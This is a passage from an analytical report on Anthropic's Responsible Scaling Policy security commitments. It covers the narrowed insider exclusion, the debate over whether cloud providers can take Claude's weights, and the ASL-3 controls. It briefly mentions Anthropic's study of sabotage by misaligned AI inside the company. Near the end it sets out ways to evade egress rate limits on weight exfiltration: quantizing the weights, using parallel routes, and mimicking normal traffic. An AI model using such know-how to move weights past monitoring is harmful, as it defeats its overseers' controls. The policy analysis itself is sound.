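| Access to weights | Central storage; managed interfaces; multi-party controls | As little access as possible, with monitoring | Temporary access that a colleague approves; research tools that never expose the weights |
| Training secrets | Only for staff who need them | Not mentioned | Clearance levels and permissions for each role |
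| Software | Tamper-proof builds; full inventory | Inventory; supply-chain security; integrity checks | Scans of all incoming packages; only approved programs on staff devices |
| Decoys | Honeypots | "Intruder deception techniques" | Honeypots that include fake model weights |
| Premises | Sweeps for intrusions | "Physical security" | Searches for surveillance devices; staged break-ins |
| Queries | Limit for each set of credentials | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
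| Attack tests | Dedicated red team with access to designs and code | Independent tests by recognised experts | Outside teams that simulate dishonest insiders and tampered software |

Anthropic can drop a planned control without the board approval and public record of changes that a revision of the policy requires. Version 2.0 commits Anthropic to publish its plans for safeguards but not to carry them out. Updates to the plans are expected at least every 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also wrote that many of the 17 controls were already in place but didn't identify which ones, so a reader can't tell what remained to be built.

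Anthropic could always revise the RSP, although *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee from February 2026, acknowledges that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Under a footnote in version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception in the 2023 version applied only if a global catastrophe was imminent.

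The planned controls are also the closest thing to the fuller lists that Anthropic had promised to publish after RAND's report. The report came out in late May 2024, but as a participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, the ASL-3 list never appeared. The October plans are a poor substitute because they describe intentions at a high level and mix them with existing measures. For ASL-2, Anthropic only reprinted the 2023 summary.

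Version 2.0 no longer contains the promise, and Anthropic did not mention the removal in the changelog. It also did not count the missing lists among the lapses it disclosed that day, all of which concerned tests of its models. Anthropic could point out that the 2023 text set no deadline and that RAND's report was less than five months old, but it did not explain why it removed a simple promise that anyone could check.

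### Should a security standard list its controls?

The 2024 rewrite replaced instructions about what to build with a required outcome, leaving the means open. Anthropic wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of risks and defences improved. It also wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that safety cases had inspired its new way of judging safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, such as the case a nuclear plant operator makes to a regulator.

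Flexibility is useful in security because attackers adapt. A fixed list of controls might force a company to maintain a honeypot that every serious hacker has learned to recognise, when the money would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic concluded from its compliance review that its policies needed more flexibility, but the problems it described were late or imperfect model tests. It gave no example of a wasteful security control from its first year.

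In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic called the new ASL-3 security standard "more vague and meta". The critic argued that Anthropic had abandoned specific duties, leaving something closer to a set of security themes than a commitment to take certain steps under certain conditions. The critic also thought the standard failed the "LeCun test", which a policy passes if it would still work at a company whose leaders shared the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses catastrophic risks from AI. Such leaders could easily conclude that their security was adequate.

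Another reader replied that the new text was more specific about what mattered most: which attackers Anthropic has to defend against, and how it should model threats and validate its defences. This persuaded the critic, who came to think that tying Anthropic to particular measures would waste resources because nobody yet knew which were best. Both still wanted more from the audits. A separate point-by-point comparison in the same discussion concluded that the security standard had not become weaker, but that both texts were "quite vague".

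The second reader was right about the attackers. The 2023 controls were less concrete than they looked, since many were only a "should" and someone still had to judge what counted as "effective honeypots". But the objection about adequacy matters more in 2024, because it now applies to the entire standard. Anthropic's staff have to convince the company's chief executive and one of its co-founders that security is adequate, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator.

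An obvious remedy is an outside auditor. A participant from Anthropic doubted that anyone could do a strong third-party audit and called it a "fabricated option". Someone from METR disagreed, writing that METR had limited capacity but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. They were mainly discussing tests of dangerous capabilities, then a young field. Security auditing is more established, and many firms are already paid to audit companies and test their networks by trying to break in. Version 2.0 expects Anthropic to use independent testers. Anthropic could have committed to publish the testers' conclusions, but it promised the public only summaries of its own reports, without sensitive details.

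The rewrite made it easier for an auditor to test security by hiring people to imitate a criminal gang or a corporate spy and seeing whether they reach the model weights. If a gang stole the weights, nobody could argue that the standard didn't cover gangs, although Anthropic could still say that it was highly protected against most attempts.

Checking individual controls became harder, mainly for Anthropic's employees, since outsiders could never see whether the company stored its weights centrally or ran honeypots. In 2023, an employee who noticed that one of these controls was missing could point to the sentence that called for it. Under version 2.0, the same employee would have to argue that Anthropic's whole case was inadequate. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helped approve that case, though complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to the board.

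## Which insiders does ASL-3 cover, and do cloud providers' staff count?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped promising that ASL-3 security would protect model weights from employees with access to the systems that handle them. The standard still covered employees without that access, unless a state had compromised them. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the site. He argued that Anthropic was breaking its policy because Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their own data centres and could take the weights if their executives wanted them. Anthropic staff replied that the May change had put this threat out of scope. The policy doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff are "insiders", but more of its wording supports Habryka's view that they are not.

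### The two footnotes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both include "internal employees" in the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers, and both give exceptions in a footnote. Anthropic kept the list in May 2025 but rewrote the footnote. The table compares the wording in the two versions.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
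|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No definition | One who "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to the systems that handle weights |
| Sophisticated insider | No definition | One who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems |
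| State-compromised insider | No definition | No definition |
| When protection will improve | During "our ASL-4 preparations" | During "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

The word "or" makes the biggest difference. In March, the standard excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but from May it excluded anyone who met either condition.

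Anthropic's May definition also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual way, to describe only an insider's access, not their skill. A new engineer with a permanent login to the systems that process weights is a sophisticated insider even if he knows little about security, while an expert hacker in Anthropic's finance department is a basic insider if she cannot get into those systems.

The definitions overlap for someone who has no access today but can ask for a few hours of it. She is a basic insider because she "does not have" access, and a sophisticated one because she "can request" it. Anthropic probably meant to exclude her from the standard, since the words about requests would otherwise add little. This could exclude most of the technical staff if any engineer can file a request, but only a small group if just a few named people can.

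Elsewhere in the policy, only the changelog on the last page mentions the change. The executive summary of version 2.2 still describes ASL-3 as strong protection against "non-state attackers", a term that ordinarily includes an engineer who steals for money.

### Who is still covered?

Three employees show what changed:

- A recruiter has no access to the systems that process weights and tries to steal a model. Both versions cover her.
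- An engineer has a permanent login to those systems and decides to sell the weights to a rival company. No state has any part in it, so version 2.1 covers him. Version 2.2 does not.
- A foreign intelligence service bribes or blackmails an employee into helping it. Version 2.2 excludes this employee whatever access they have. Version 2.1 excluded them only if they were highly sophisticated.

In March, it was already unclear whether ASL-3 covered an insider recruited by an intelligence service. The footnote covered such a recruit if they had no special skill, but the main text excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The new footnote removed the conflict by excluding such recruits.

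The engineer matters more, because he can do much more damage than the recruiter and no other part of the policy had excluded him. His case is also unclear if the rival company approaches him first. Corporate espionage teams are in scope and sophisticated insiders are not, but Anthropic didn't say which rule applies when a team works through an insider. The policy could mean that Anthropic must still stop the rival, or that any attacker in scope falls out of scope by bribing a sophisticated insider.

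An honest engineer whose account a criminal gang takes over should be an easier case, because the gang is the attacker and gangs are in scope. But a reader in the thread under Habryka's post quoted the objection that hackers typically work by taking over an insider's access, so if the exception applies to a large share of technical staff, Anthropic may not be able to keep out organised crime without meeting the old standard. That seems right. A server can't distinguish a dishonest engineer from a thief using an engineer's account, so many of the same defences apply to both.

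Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against insiders, and it could still run strict controls on people whom the standard excludes, including its engineers. But it no longer had to show that those controls would work before it called its security ASL-3.

### Are Anthropic's reasons good?

In version 2.2's changelog, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Two concern the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, and the third concerns the threshold for automated AI research, AI R&D-4.

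Anthropic's first reason was that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to the weapons scenario. But this applies equally to theft by criminals and hacktivists, and Anthropic kept both groups in scope. To exclude only insiders, it needed a reason to think that an angry engineer is less likely than a hacktivist to publish the weights.

How theft compares with jailbreaks as a risk also depends on how well Anthropic prevents jailbreaks. A model that reaches CBRN-3 must also meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and the better that standard prevents jailbreaks, the more of the remaining risk comes from theft.

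Anthropic's next reason was that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model, too few to affect the risk much. This is reasonable, since a few dozen people whom the company has interviewed and vetted should include fewer would-be thieves than the whole outside world, and very few of them would want to help a terrorist. However, it takes only one thief to release a model, and staff with access start much closer to the weights than anyone else. The argument is also hard to check without a number, because the definition could fit 50 people or 1,000, and the argument is much stronger for 50.

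For AI research, Anthropic's reason was that the danger is generally sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft. Anthropic (2025) has since studied that danger in a separate pilot report, which assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. METR reviewed the work. This supports the view that protection against theft isn't the main defence at this threshold.

But sabotage from within is a kind of insider threat. A model that does a researcher's job will probably need similar access, and a rule that stops a trusted engineer from acting alone should also restrain a model working in the engineer's place. If Anthropic is mainly worried about sabotage, it has a good reason to keep the standard's controls on trusted insiders.

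Version 2.2 also still requires ASL-3 security at this threshold, which makes sense only if theft matters there. If it does, the most likely thief is a rival company or a government that wants its own automated researcher, and either might well start by approaching an insider.

Overall, Anthropic's reasons are fairly convincing for a threat from amateur terrorists and weak for one from competitors.

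### Eight days before ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 had taken effect eight days earlier.

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He welcomed the new protections but said that safety policies are not supposed to work this way. He had some sympathy for the view that security matters little for the weapons threshold, but he considered it very important for AI research, and thought that the AI research threshold that requires ASL-3 security should probably require ASL-4. He added that other companies had made worse security commitments.

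Greenblatt also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, and that outsiders had to trust the company a good deal to rule this out. Whether he was right depends partly on when Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the weapons threshold for Opus 4. The policy required ASL-3 security only for a model that needed it, and Anthropic stated in both versions that all its current models needed only ASL-2. But Opus 4 existed before its release, and if Anthropic had already reached that conclusion, it had to protect the stored weights to the old standard or with equally strong interim measures.

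A more modest suspicion is that Anthropic had broken no rule by 14 May but would have failed the old test on 22 May. Nothing in the changelog rules this out. Anthropic argued that protection against trusted insiders was unnecessary but did not say whether it had such protection. If its controls already met the March wording, a sentence saying so would have removed most of the suspicion.

Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had expected it might need ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that it then decided "proactively" to release Opus 4 under ASL-3. It also wrote that it wanted its protections ready before it might need them, and that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests.

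These preparations can support either side. A company writing its first formal case that it meets a standard could naturally discover that the standard covers people it was never meant to cover. But when Anthropic revised the policy on 31 March, after considering ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, it left the insider footnote unchanged. It changed its mind in the six weeks before that version was replaced, while it was preparing to apply the standard for the first time.

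It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic made the change quietly. The company published the change and its reasons before activating ASL-3, as its rules required. Those rules set no waiting period, so Anthropic could lower a standard one week and meet it the next without breaking them. The change also got less attention than it might have. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a report Obsolete published the same month, dealt with Anthropic's promises about ASL-4.

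### The argument about cloud providers

Habryka published his post on the day in November 2025 when Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months before, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, had raised the issue in public earlier still. The argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
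2. The weights of models that need ASL-3 security sit in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could get the weights.

If all four are true, Anthropic is not highly protected against an attacker it promised to stop.

The attacker list does include corporate espionage teams without qualification, so the first premise is correct on that point. The standard's main sentence gives Anthropic some room, because it requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which could be true even if three companies were left out. But if "most" let Anthropic leave out whichever attackers were best placed to succeed, listing who was in scope would have had little point.

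To support the second premise, Habryka pointed out that customers could use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds in many parts of the world, and that Microsoft had just begun to offer it. This evidence is indirect but good, because a model has to run somewhere and a cloud company's customers usually get the company's own machines. Anthropic's replies did not dispute it.

The last two premises are much less certain. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on how to protect a model even from people with physical access to the hardware. Most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice, so he inferred that the data centres Anthropic uses do not fully meet them. One commenter replied that he was confusing being near a machine with being able to read its data. The commenter explained that Amazon built its Nitro System so that none of its staff can see customers'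 data, and the security company NCC Group examined the system and found no gaps that undermined this claim.

Habryka was not persuaded, and thought a mildly sophisticated team with unrestricted access to the hardware would succeed. NCC Group's conclusion, as the commenter quoted it, was about what an employee of the cloud company could do. Habryka was worried about the company itself acting on an executive's orders, which is harder to design against. Neither of them had tested the machines that run Claude, so Habryka's final premise is an informed guess.

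Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Max Hodak disagreed with him on Twitter. He thought there was almost no chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its own American customers, because theft would be a felony and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain.

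The low probability matters more for how worried anyone should be than for whether Anthropic kept its word, because Anthropic defined the standard by type of attacker and made no exception for attackers with little motive. Habryka also noted that the three companies have more reason than most to want Claude's weights, because they compete with Anthropic in AI.

In a postscript that he marked as much less certain, Habryka guessed that the Microsoft deal had made things worse. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so other attackers might get in too. Habryka was prompted to publish by a concern that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had raised.

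Habryka complained that Anthropic had made a promise and wasn't keeping it. He was not asking for stronger security. He wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, partly because companies might race less if rivals could steal the results. He thought the arrangement with cloud providers was not especially reckless, and that Anthropic's security commitments had been unrealistically ambitious from the start.

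### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, opened a LessWrong account to respond. He wrote that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys Claude, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he would agree that Anthropic had violated the policy if it had made any. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

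This does not quite answer the argument, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere and still be unable to stop a data center's owner from extracting the weights. Habryka therefore asked Clinton whether he was confident that none of the providers could do so even with support from senior executives, and said that a yes would settle the matter. According to Habryka, Clinton replied by email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some brief comments off the record.

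Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, gave the same answer in the thread, saying the last page of version 2.2 made clear that this threat was out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft given AI's capabilities at the time.

Habryka replied that "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He argued that if the term included staff at partner companies, Anthropic could send unprotected weights to its competitors' chief executives and still comply, because the recipients would be insiders. He had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and none outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

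Habryka also gave the policy to Claude and Google's Gemini and cited their answers, which both supported his position. These answers add little to his argument. Gemini's answer incorrectly described the footnote as defining insiders specifically as internal employees.

Karnofsky said he had looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed closer to his own reading. He thinks people with authorised access to something form a natural group. In his view, they are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and well vetted. But he admitted his reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

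Karnofsky also said that his main concern at ASL-3 was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that "security that screens off most opportunistic attackers" was enough to contain that danger. This is almost exactly the goal Anthropic set for ASL-2. He was giving a personal opinion, but if others at Anthropic shared it, the company had written a standard considerably stricter than they thought the weapons threat required. That would help explain why it was willing to narrow the standard.

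Habryka then estimated that Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to model weights, but the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger category. Karnofsky did not know why the footnote was worded that way, even after asking colleagues.

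Under his narrower definition, ASL-3 again covers most of the cloud companies' staff. A data centre manager who can touch the machines but has no permission to access the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 has to protect against him. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said the decision was not his and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected.

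Their disagreement shifted from what the policy means to how secure the data centres are. Outsiders can judge the policy's meaning from its text but have almost no evidence about the data centres' security. Karnofsky's final position is hard to reconcile with Clinton's reported email. The May update answers the whole concern only if all the people Habryka was worried about count as sophisticated insiders, but Karnofsky's definition covers only some of them, presumably the few whom the partnerships authorise to access the weights.

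### Which reading fits the text?

The position of the footnote is the best evidence for Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and describes which employees the standard excludes, so it would be a strange place to exempt the staff of other companies. The changelog also supports this reading, since Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft.

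Appendix B of version 2.2, which sets out ASL-2, also separates the two groups. Anthropic discusses vendors and suppliers under "Supply chain" and its insider risk programme under "Workforce", next to security training for employees. This is weaker evidence because the appendix describes a different standard, but Anthropic probably uses "insider" the same way in both.

Karnofsky's best evidence is that the definitions describe "an insider" by what the person can access and never mention who employs them. An Amazon technician with a permanent login to the servers that run Claude fits the definition of a sophisticated insider, if he counts as an insider at all. Security specialists sometimes use the word this broadly. In the thread under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a reader who searched RAND's report on securing weights found one passage that seemed to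 allow for insiders who were not employees, though nearly all the others mentioned only employees.

Only the standard's clause on third-party environments directly addresses weights held on another organization's premises. Under this clause, Anthropic is to document how its models meet the other criteria in those environments. The May change did not alter it.

It rules out the most extreme consequence Habryka drew. Anthropic couldn't hand its weights to a competitor's chief executive and forget about them, because it would have to show how the standard's criteria applied on the competitor's machines. Karnofsky made the related point that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident.

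But the clause doesn't identify the attackers. It could mean that Anthropic must protect the weights from outsiders who break into Amazon, or that it must also protect them from Amazon. The second reading gives more weight to the word "criteria". The criteria include a threat model that captures the risks of theft, and anyone writing one carefully would surely consider the owner of the machines. Yet Anthropic could list Amazon as an attacker and then mark it as out of scope. The criterion also requires only documentation, which Anthropic could complete without publishing.

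Another exclusion may fit the cloud companies better than the insider footnote does. ASL-3 also excludes about ten non-state groups that have "state-level resourcing or backing" and can develop novel attacks using zero-days. Habryka dismissed this because the companies would not be acting for a state and would not need such attacks. However, state-level resources are enough without state backing, and a group need only be capable of such attacks, not use them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the resources of a medium-sized state and employ many of the world's best security engineers. Habryka's stronger objection is that if these three count, many other organisations might too, and the total would soon pass ten. Clinton and Karnofsky relied on the insider footnote instead.

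On balance, the policy's text supports Habryka's view of who is an insider. A cloud provider's staff are outsiders under the most natural reading, and an espionage team among them is within ASL-3's scope. That alone would not prove that Anthropic violated the policy, since its protections might be good enough to stop such a team.

Anthropic did not define "insider" or say whether "access" means permission to use a system, a working login or the ability to walk up to it. An executive who has no login but can order someone else to use theirs is hard to classify under any of these meanings. A corporate espionage team that works through a person with authorised access fits both the in-scope and the out-of-scope categories.

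Where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic's rule is to follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. So when Anthropic concedes that the text is unclear, its own reading prevails, and it can decide whom it has promised to protect the weights from.

Habryka would have preferred an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic use a word other than "insider" for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define the term. None of these changes would have weakened Anthropic's security, and the exception would have openly excused it from a promise that he thought it could not keep. Karnofsky's broader view was that such a detailed policy was probably a mistake, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. Anthropic's next update was the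 2026 rewrite. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka's comment on the rewrite that the old policy had been "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it.

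## What did Anthropic put in place when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 weapons threshold, though it had not shown that the model had done so. To prepare for ASL-3, the company added more than 100 security controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights, a block on unapproved software on staff devices, and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic has publicly described the main controls but has published little evidence of how well they work.

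### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to remain adequate. But it had improved somewhat on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. The company started early because it wanted its new protections ready in advance. It also expected to find problems in them and wanted to begin fixing those problems, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

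Opus 4 concerned Anthropic more because it did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Some of the testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

On the day it released Opus 4, Anthropic was still studying whether the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training build a weapon. It said it might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model could not. It had already determined that the model did not need ASL-4.

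Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but the policy probably left it little choice. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic was no longer unsure about later models. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) classed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as capable enough to require ASL-3.

### Attackers, assets and routes to the weights

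Anthropic's list of attackers in the 2025 report mostly follows version 2.2 of the policy, but the exclusions are worded differently. The policy excludes state programmes that target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The report excludes all "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". APT is the security industry's term for hackers who break in and stay hidden for a long time. Most work for states, but security companies have also applied the label to some criminal gangs. If Anthropic designed its defences around the report's wording, it may have prepared for slightly fewer attackers than the policy requires. The wording may also just be loose shorthand for the same exclusions.

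Anthropic considered only the model weights, leaving customer data and other secrets to its wider security programme. Its experts had advised that AI could contribute to a weapon mostly by helping with long, error-prone work over many conversations. A terrorist with a stolen copy of the model could get that help for as long as they wanted, without being monitored.

It then considered six kinds of attack:

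- hacking or stealing employees' laptops and phones;
- tampering with a supplier, such as the maker of a software library or a cloud provider;
- breaking into an office, planting surveillance devices or coercing an employee;
- attacking Anthropic's cloud systems, for example through a badly configured server;
- turning limited access into access to the weights;
- getting the data out.

A thief normally has to combine several of these. Someone who gets in through a laptop still has to reach the weights and then copy them out, so Anthropic has a chance to stop the theft at each stage. Unnamed outside partners checked the analysis, and Anthropic staged attacks to look for missing controls.

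### Access, software and code changes

Under two-party authorization, which Anthropic had planned in 2024, no employee can access the model weights without a colleague's approval. Each request also requires a physical security key, and the permission expires automatically.

Suppose a criminal gang tricks an engineer into typing a password on a fake login page. The gang still cannot log in without the key. If it takes over the engineer's laptop and manages to send a request, a colleague sees a request that the engineer never mentioned. Because access expires, a gang that breaks in on Friday cannot use a permission granted on Monday.

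The control is weaker against an intruder who waits for a genuine approval and then uses the engineer's open session. It also depends on the second person paying attention, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Anthropic did not publish how many people can approve access or how often they refuse.

Anthropic's devices run only programs that the company has approved, whereas a traditional antivirus program blocks those it recognises as harmful. A virus that nobody has seen before therefore fails to start. Anthropic combined this control with software that watches each device for suspicious activity, and claimed only that the two together block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker can instead misuse an approved program that researchers can hardly work without, such as a browser or a tool for running scripts.

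Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code connected to the weights or to its security systems. Otherwise, an attacker might bypass the approval system by editing the code that runs it. Some changes now need extra reviews, each change carries a cryptographic signature, and designated teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an attacker who learned how to get harmful code past Claude could probably do it again.

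Anthropic acknowledged that most of the remaining controls are familiar. For lifecycle security and monitoring, it largely listed measures from its 2024 plans, such as vetted hardware sellers, scans of outside software, central logs and honeypots. Those plans did not mention two of its access controls, time limits on login sessions and procedures for securely destroying old storage media.

### How limits on outgoing data buy time

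Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data more unusual and experimental than the other controls. These limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. They take advantage of the weights' size, which makes them slower to copy and therefore harder to steal than most secrets.

The real size of Claude's weights is not public, although Anthropic has described them as "multi-terabyte". For illustration, suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

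| Speed of outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | About 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | About 18.5 days |

Now suppose the security team needs six hours to notice the transfer and cut it off. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have finished more than five hours earlier. If the limit holds the transfer to 100 megabits a second, the thief would have only about 270 gigabytes, or 13.5% of the file, which is probably useless without the rest.

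A limit can also make theft easier to notice, because a steady transfer at the maximum speed stands out on a system that normally sends out very little. Anthropic reported a more immediate benefit from setting limits, which required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. This improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

But the extra time helps only if someone is watching. A 44-hour transfer that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends at 2 p.m. on Sunday, so a team that works only on weekdays would miss it.

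A thief can also shorten the transfer. Storing each of the model's numbers at a quarter of the original precision would cut 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality, and reduce the copying time from 44 hours to 11. Using ten separate routes, each limited to 100 megabits per second, would cut the original 44 hours to less than five, so the limit has to apply to all routes combined. A thief might instead send the weights slowly enough to look like ordinary traffic. Two terabytes is as much data as 500 million answers of 4 kilobytes each, and a popular chatbot eventually sends that much text to its customers.

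The limit does not stop a person who walks out with a storage drive or an administrator who can switch it off. It also does not protect training methods, which may fit in a short document.

In May 2025 Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights without detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised many of its systems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

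### How much did Anthropic show?

The table sets Anthropic's 2025 report against the standard's four criteria and breaks the longest one, security frameworks, into its parts.

| Criterion | What Anthropic published in May 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | The attackers, the asset and six kinds of attack | Partial: readers can check the list but not the analysis behind it |
| Frameworks: access, lifecycle, monitoring | Names and short descriptions of controls | Asserted, with no test results |
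| Frameworks: resourcing | 5.2% of employees in security or related work | A precise figure, but Anthropic's own count |
| Frameworks: existing guidance | Four certifications and a list of standards | Outside audits, mostly of general security |
| Audits | Past reviews of the design; plans for more tests | Asserted, with no named auditors or published findings |
| Third-party environments | Nine kinds of control that partners must have | Asserted, with no results for any partner |

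The security staffing figure of about 5.2% is only just within the expected range of roughly 5-10%. It is also well below the 8% or so that Anthropic reportedly had a year earlier, if both figures count the same jobs. The security team may well have grown in that year, but more slowly than the rest of the company.

The certifications are the best outside evidence of Anthropic's security. Anthropic had four, all of which required audits: SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks that controls worked over a period of time; ISO 27001, for managing information security; ISO 42001, for managing AI; and CSA STAR Level 2, for cloud security. They make it unlikely that the security programme existed only in documents, but none of them tests whether a criminal gang could steal Claude's weights. Companies usually show the full SOC 2 report only to customers and partners who agree to keep it confidential.

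Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's "initial ASL-3 design of controls" and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements, which makes the review more believable than if it had found nothing. But a review of a design can't show whether staff follow it. The policy expected Anthropic to have auditors test a sample of its controls in operation, but the company reported no results from such a test. It described a process for investigating and fixing audit findings but did not name the managers who received them.

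Anthropic tested its defenses against realistic attacks by paying outside specialists to try to break in and by running a bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws. It promised to continue both. It did not say whether any tester had reached the model weights or how long they had tried. Readers would have learned more from a result such as "two teams spent six weeks trying and failed" than from the names of another 50 controls, and publishing it would not have helped an attacker much.

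Anthropic provides even less evidence about its cloud partners, only one entry in a table. The entry includes "insider threat protections", so Anthropic does expect partners to guard against their own staff. Those protections would not help if the partner itself decided to take the weights, which is the case at issue in the dispute over cloud providers.

In its report, Anthropic said it believed its measures against misuse by customers met the standard's main test. It made no matching statement about security, though activating the standard implied one. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large company has exceptions, for example for an old system that cannot run the new software, but a thief needs only one. Anthropic did not say how many it had.

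### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes ten notable controls for protecting weights. They still include limits on outgoing data, two-party approval and a restriction to approved software. Others are more specific than in 2025. People with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and technical rules stop anyone from saving weights outside approved storage. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, so someone who steals a login token can't use it from their own computer.

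Anthropic no longer called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, but it did not publish the maximum speed they allow. It claimed only that the limits make a large data theft slower and easier to detect.

Anthropic's explanation for leaving out state attackers also changed. In the policy, it reasoned that the model would not make them much more dangerous. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved", a reason that applies whether or not a state would benefit from stealing the model.

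Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In mid-November Anthropic still listed it as the latest. A cybersecurity blog, ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten kinds of control as in February. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer can currently stop the most capable states and insiders. It also expects the job to get harder:

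- New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try.
- AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers will become more capable.
- Stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to misuse Claude by other means, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

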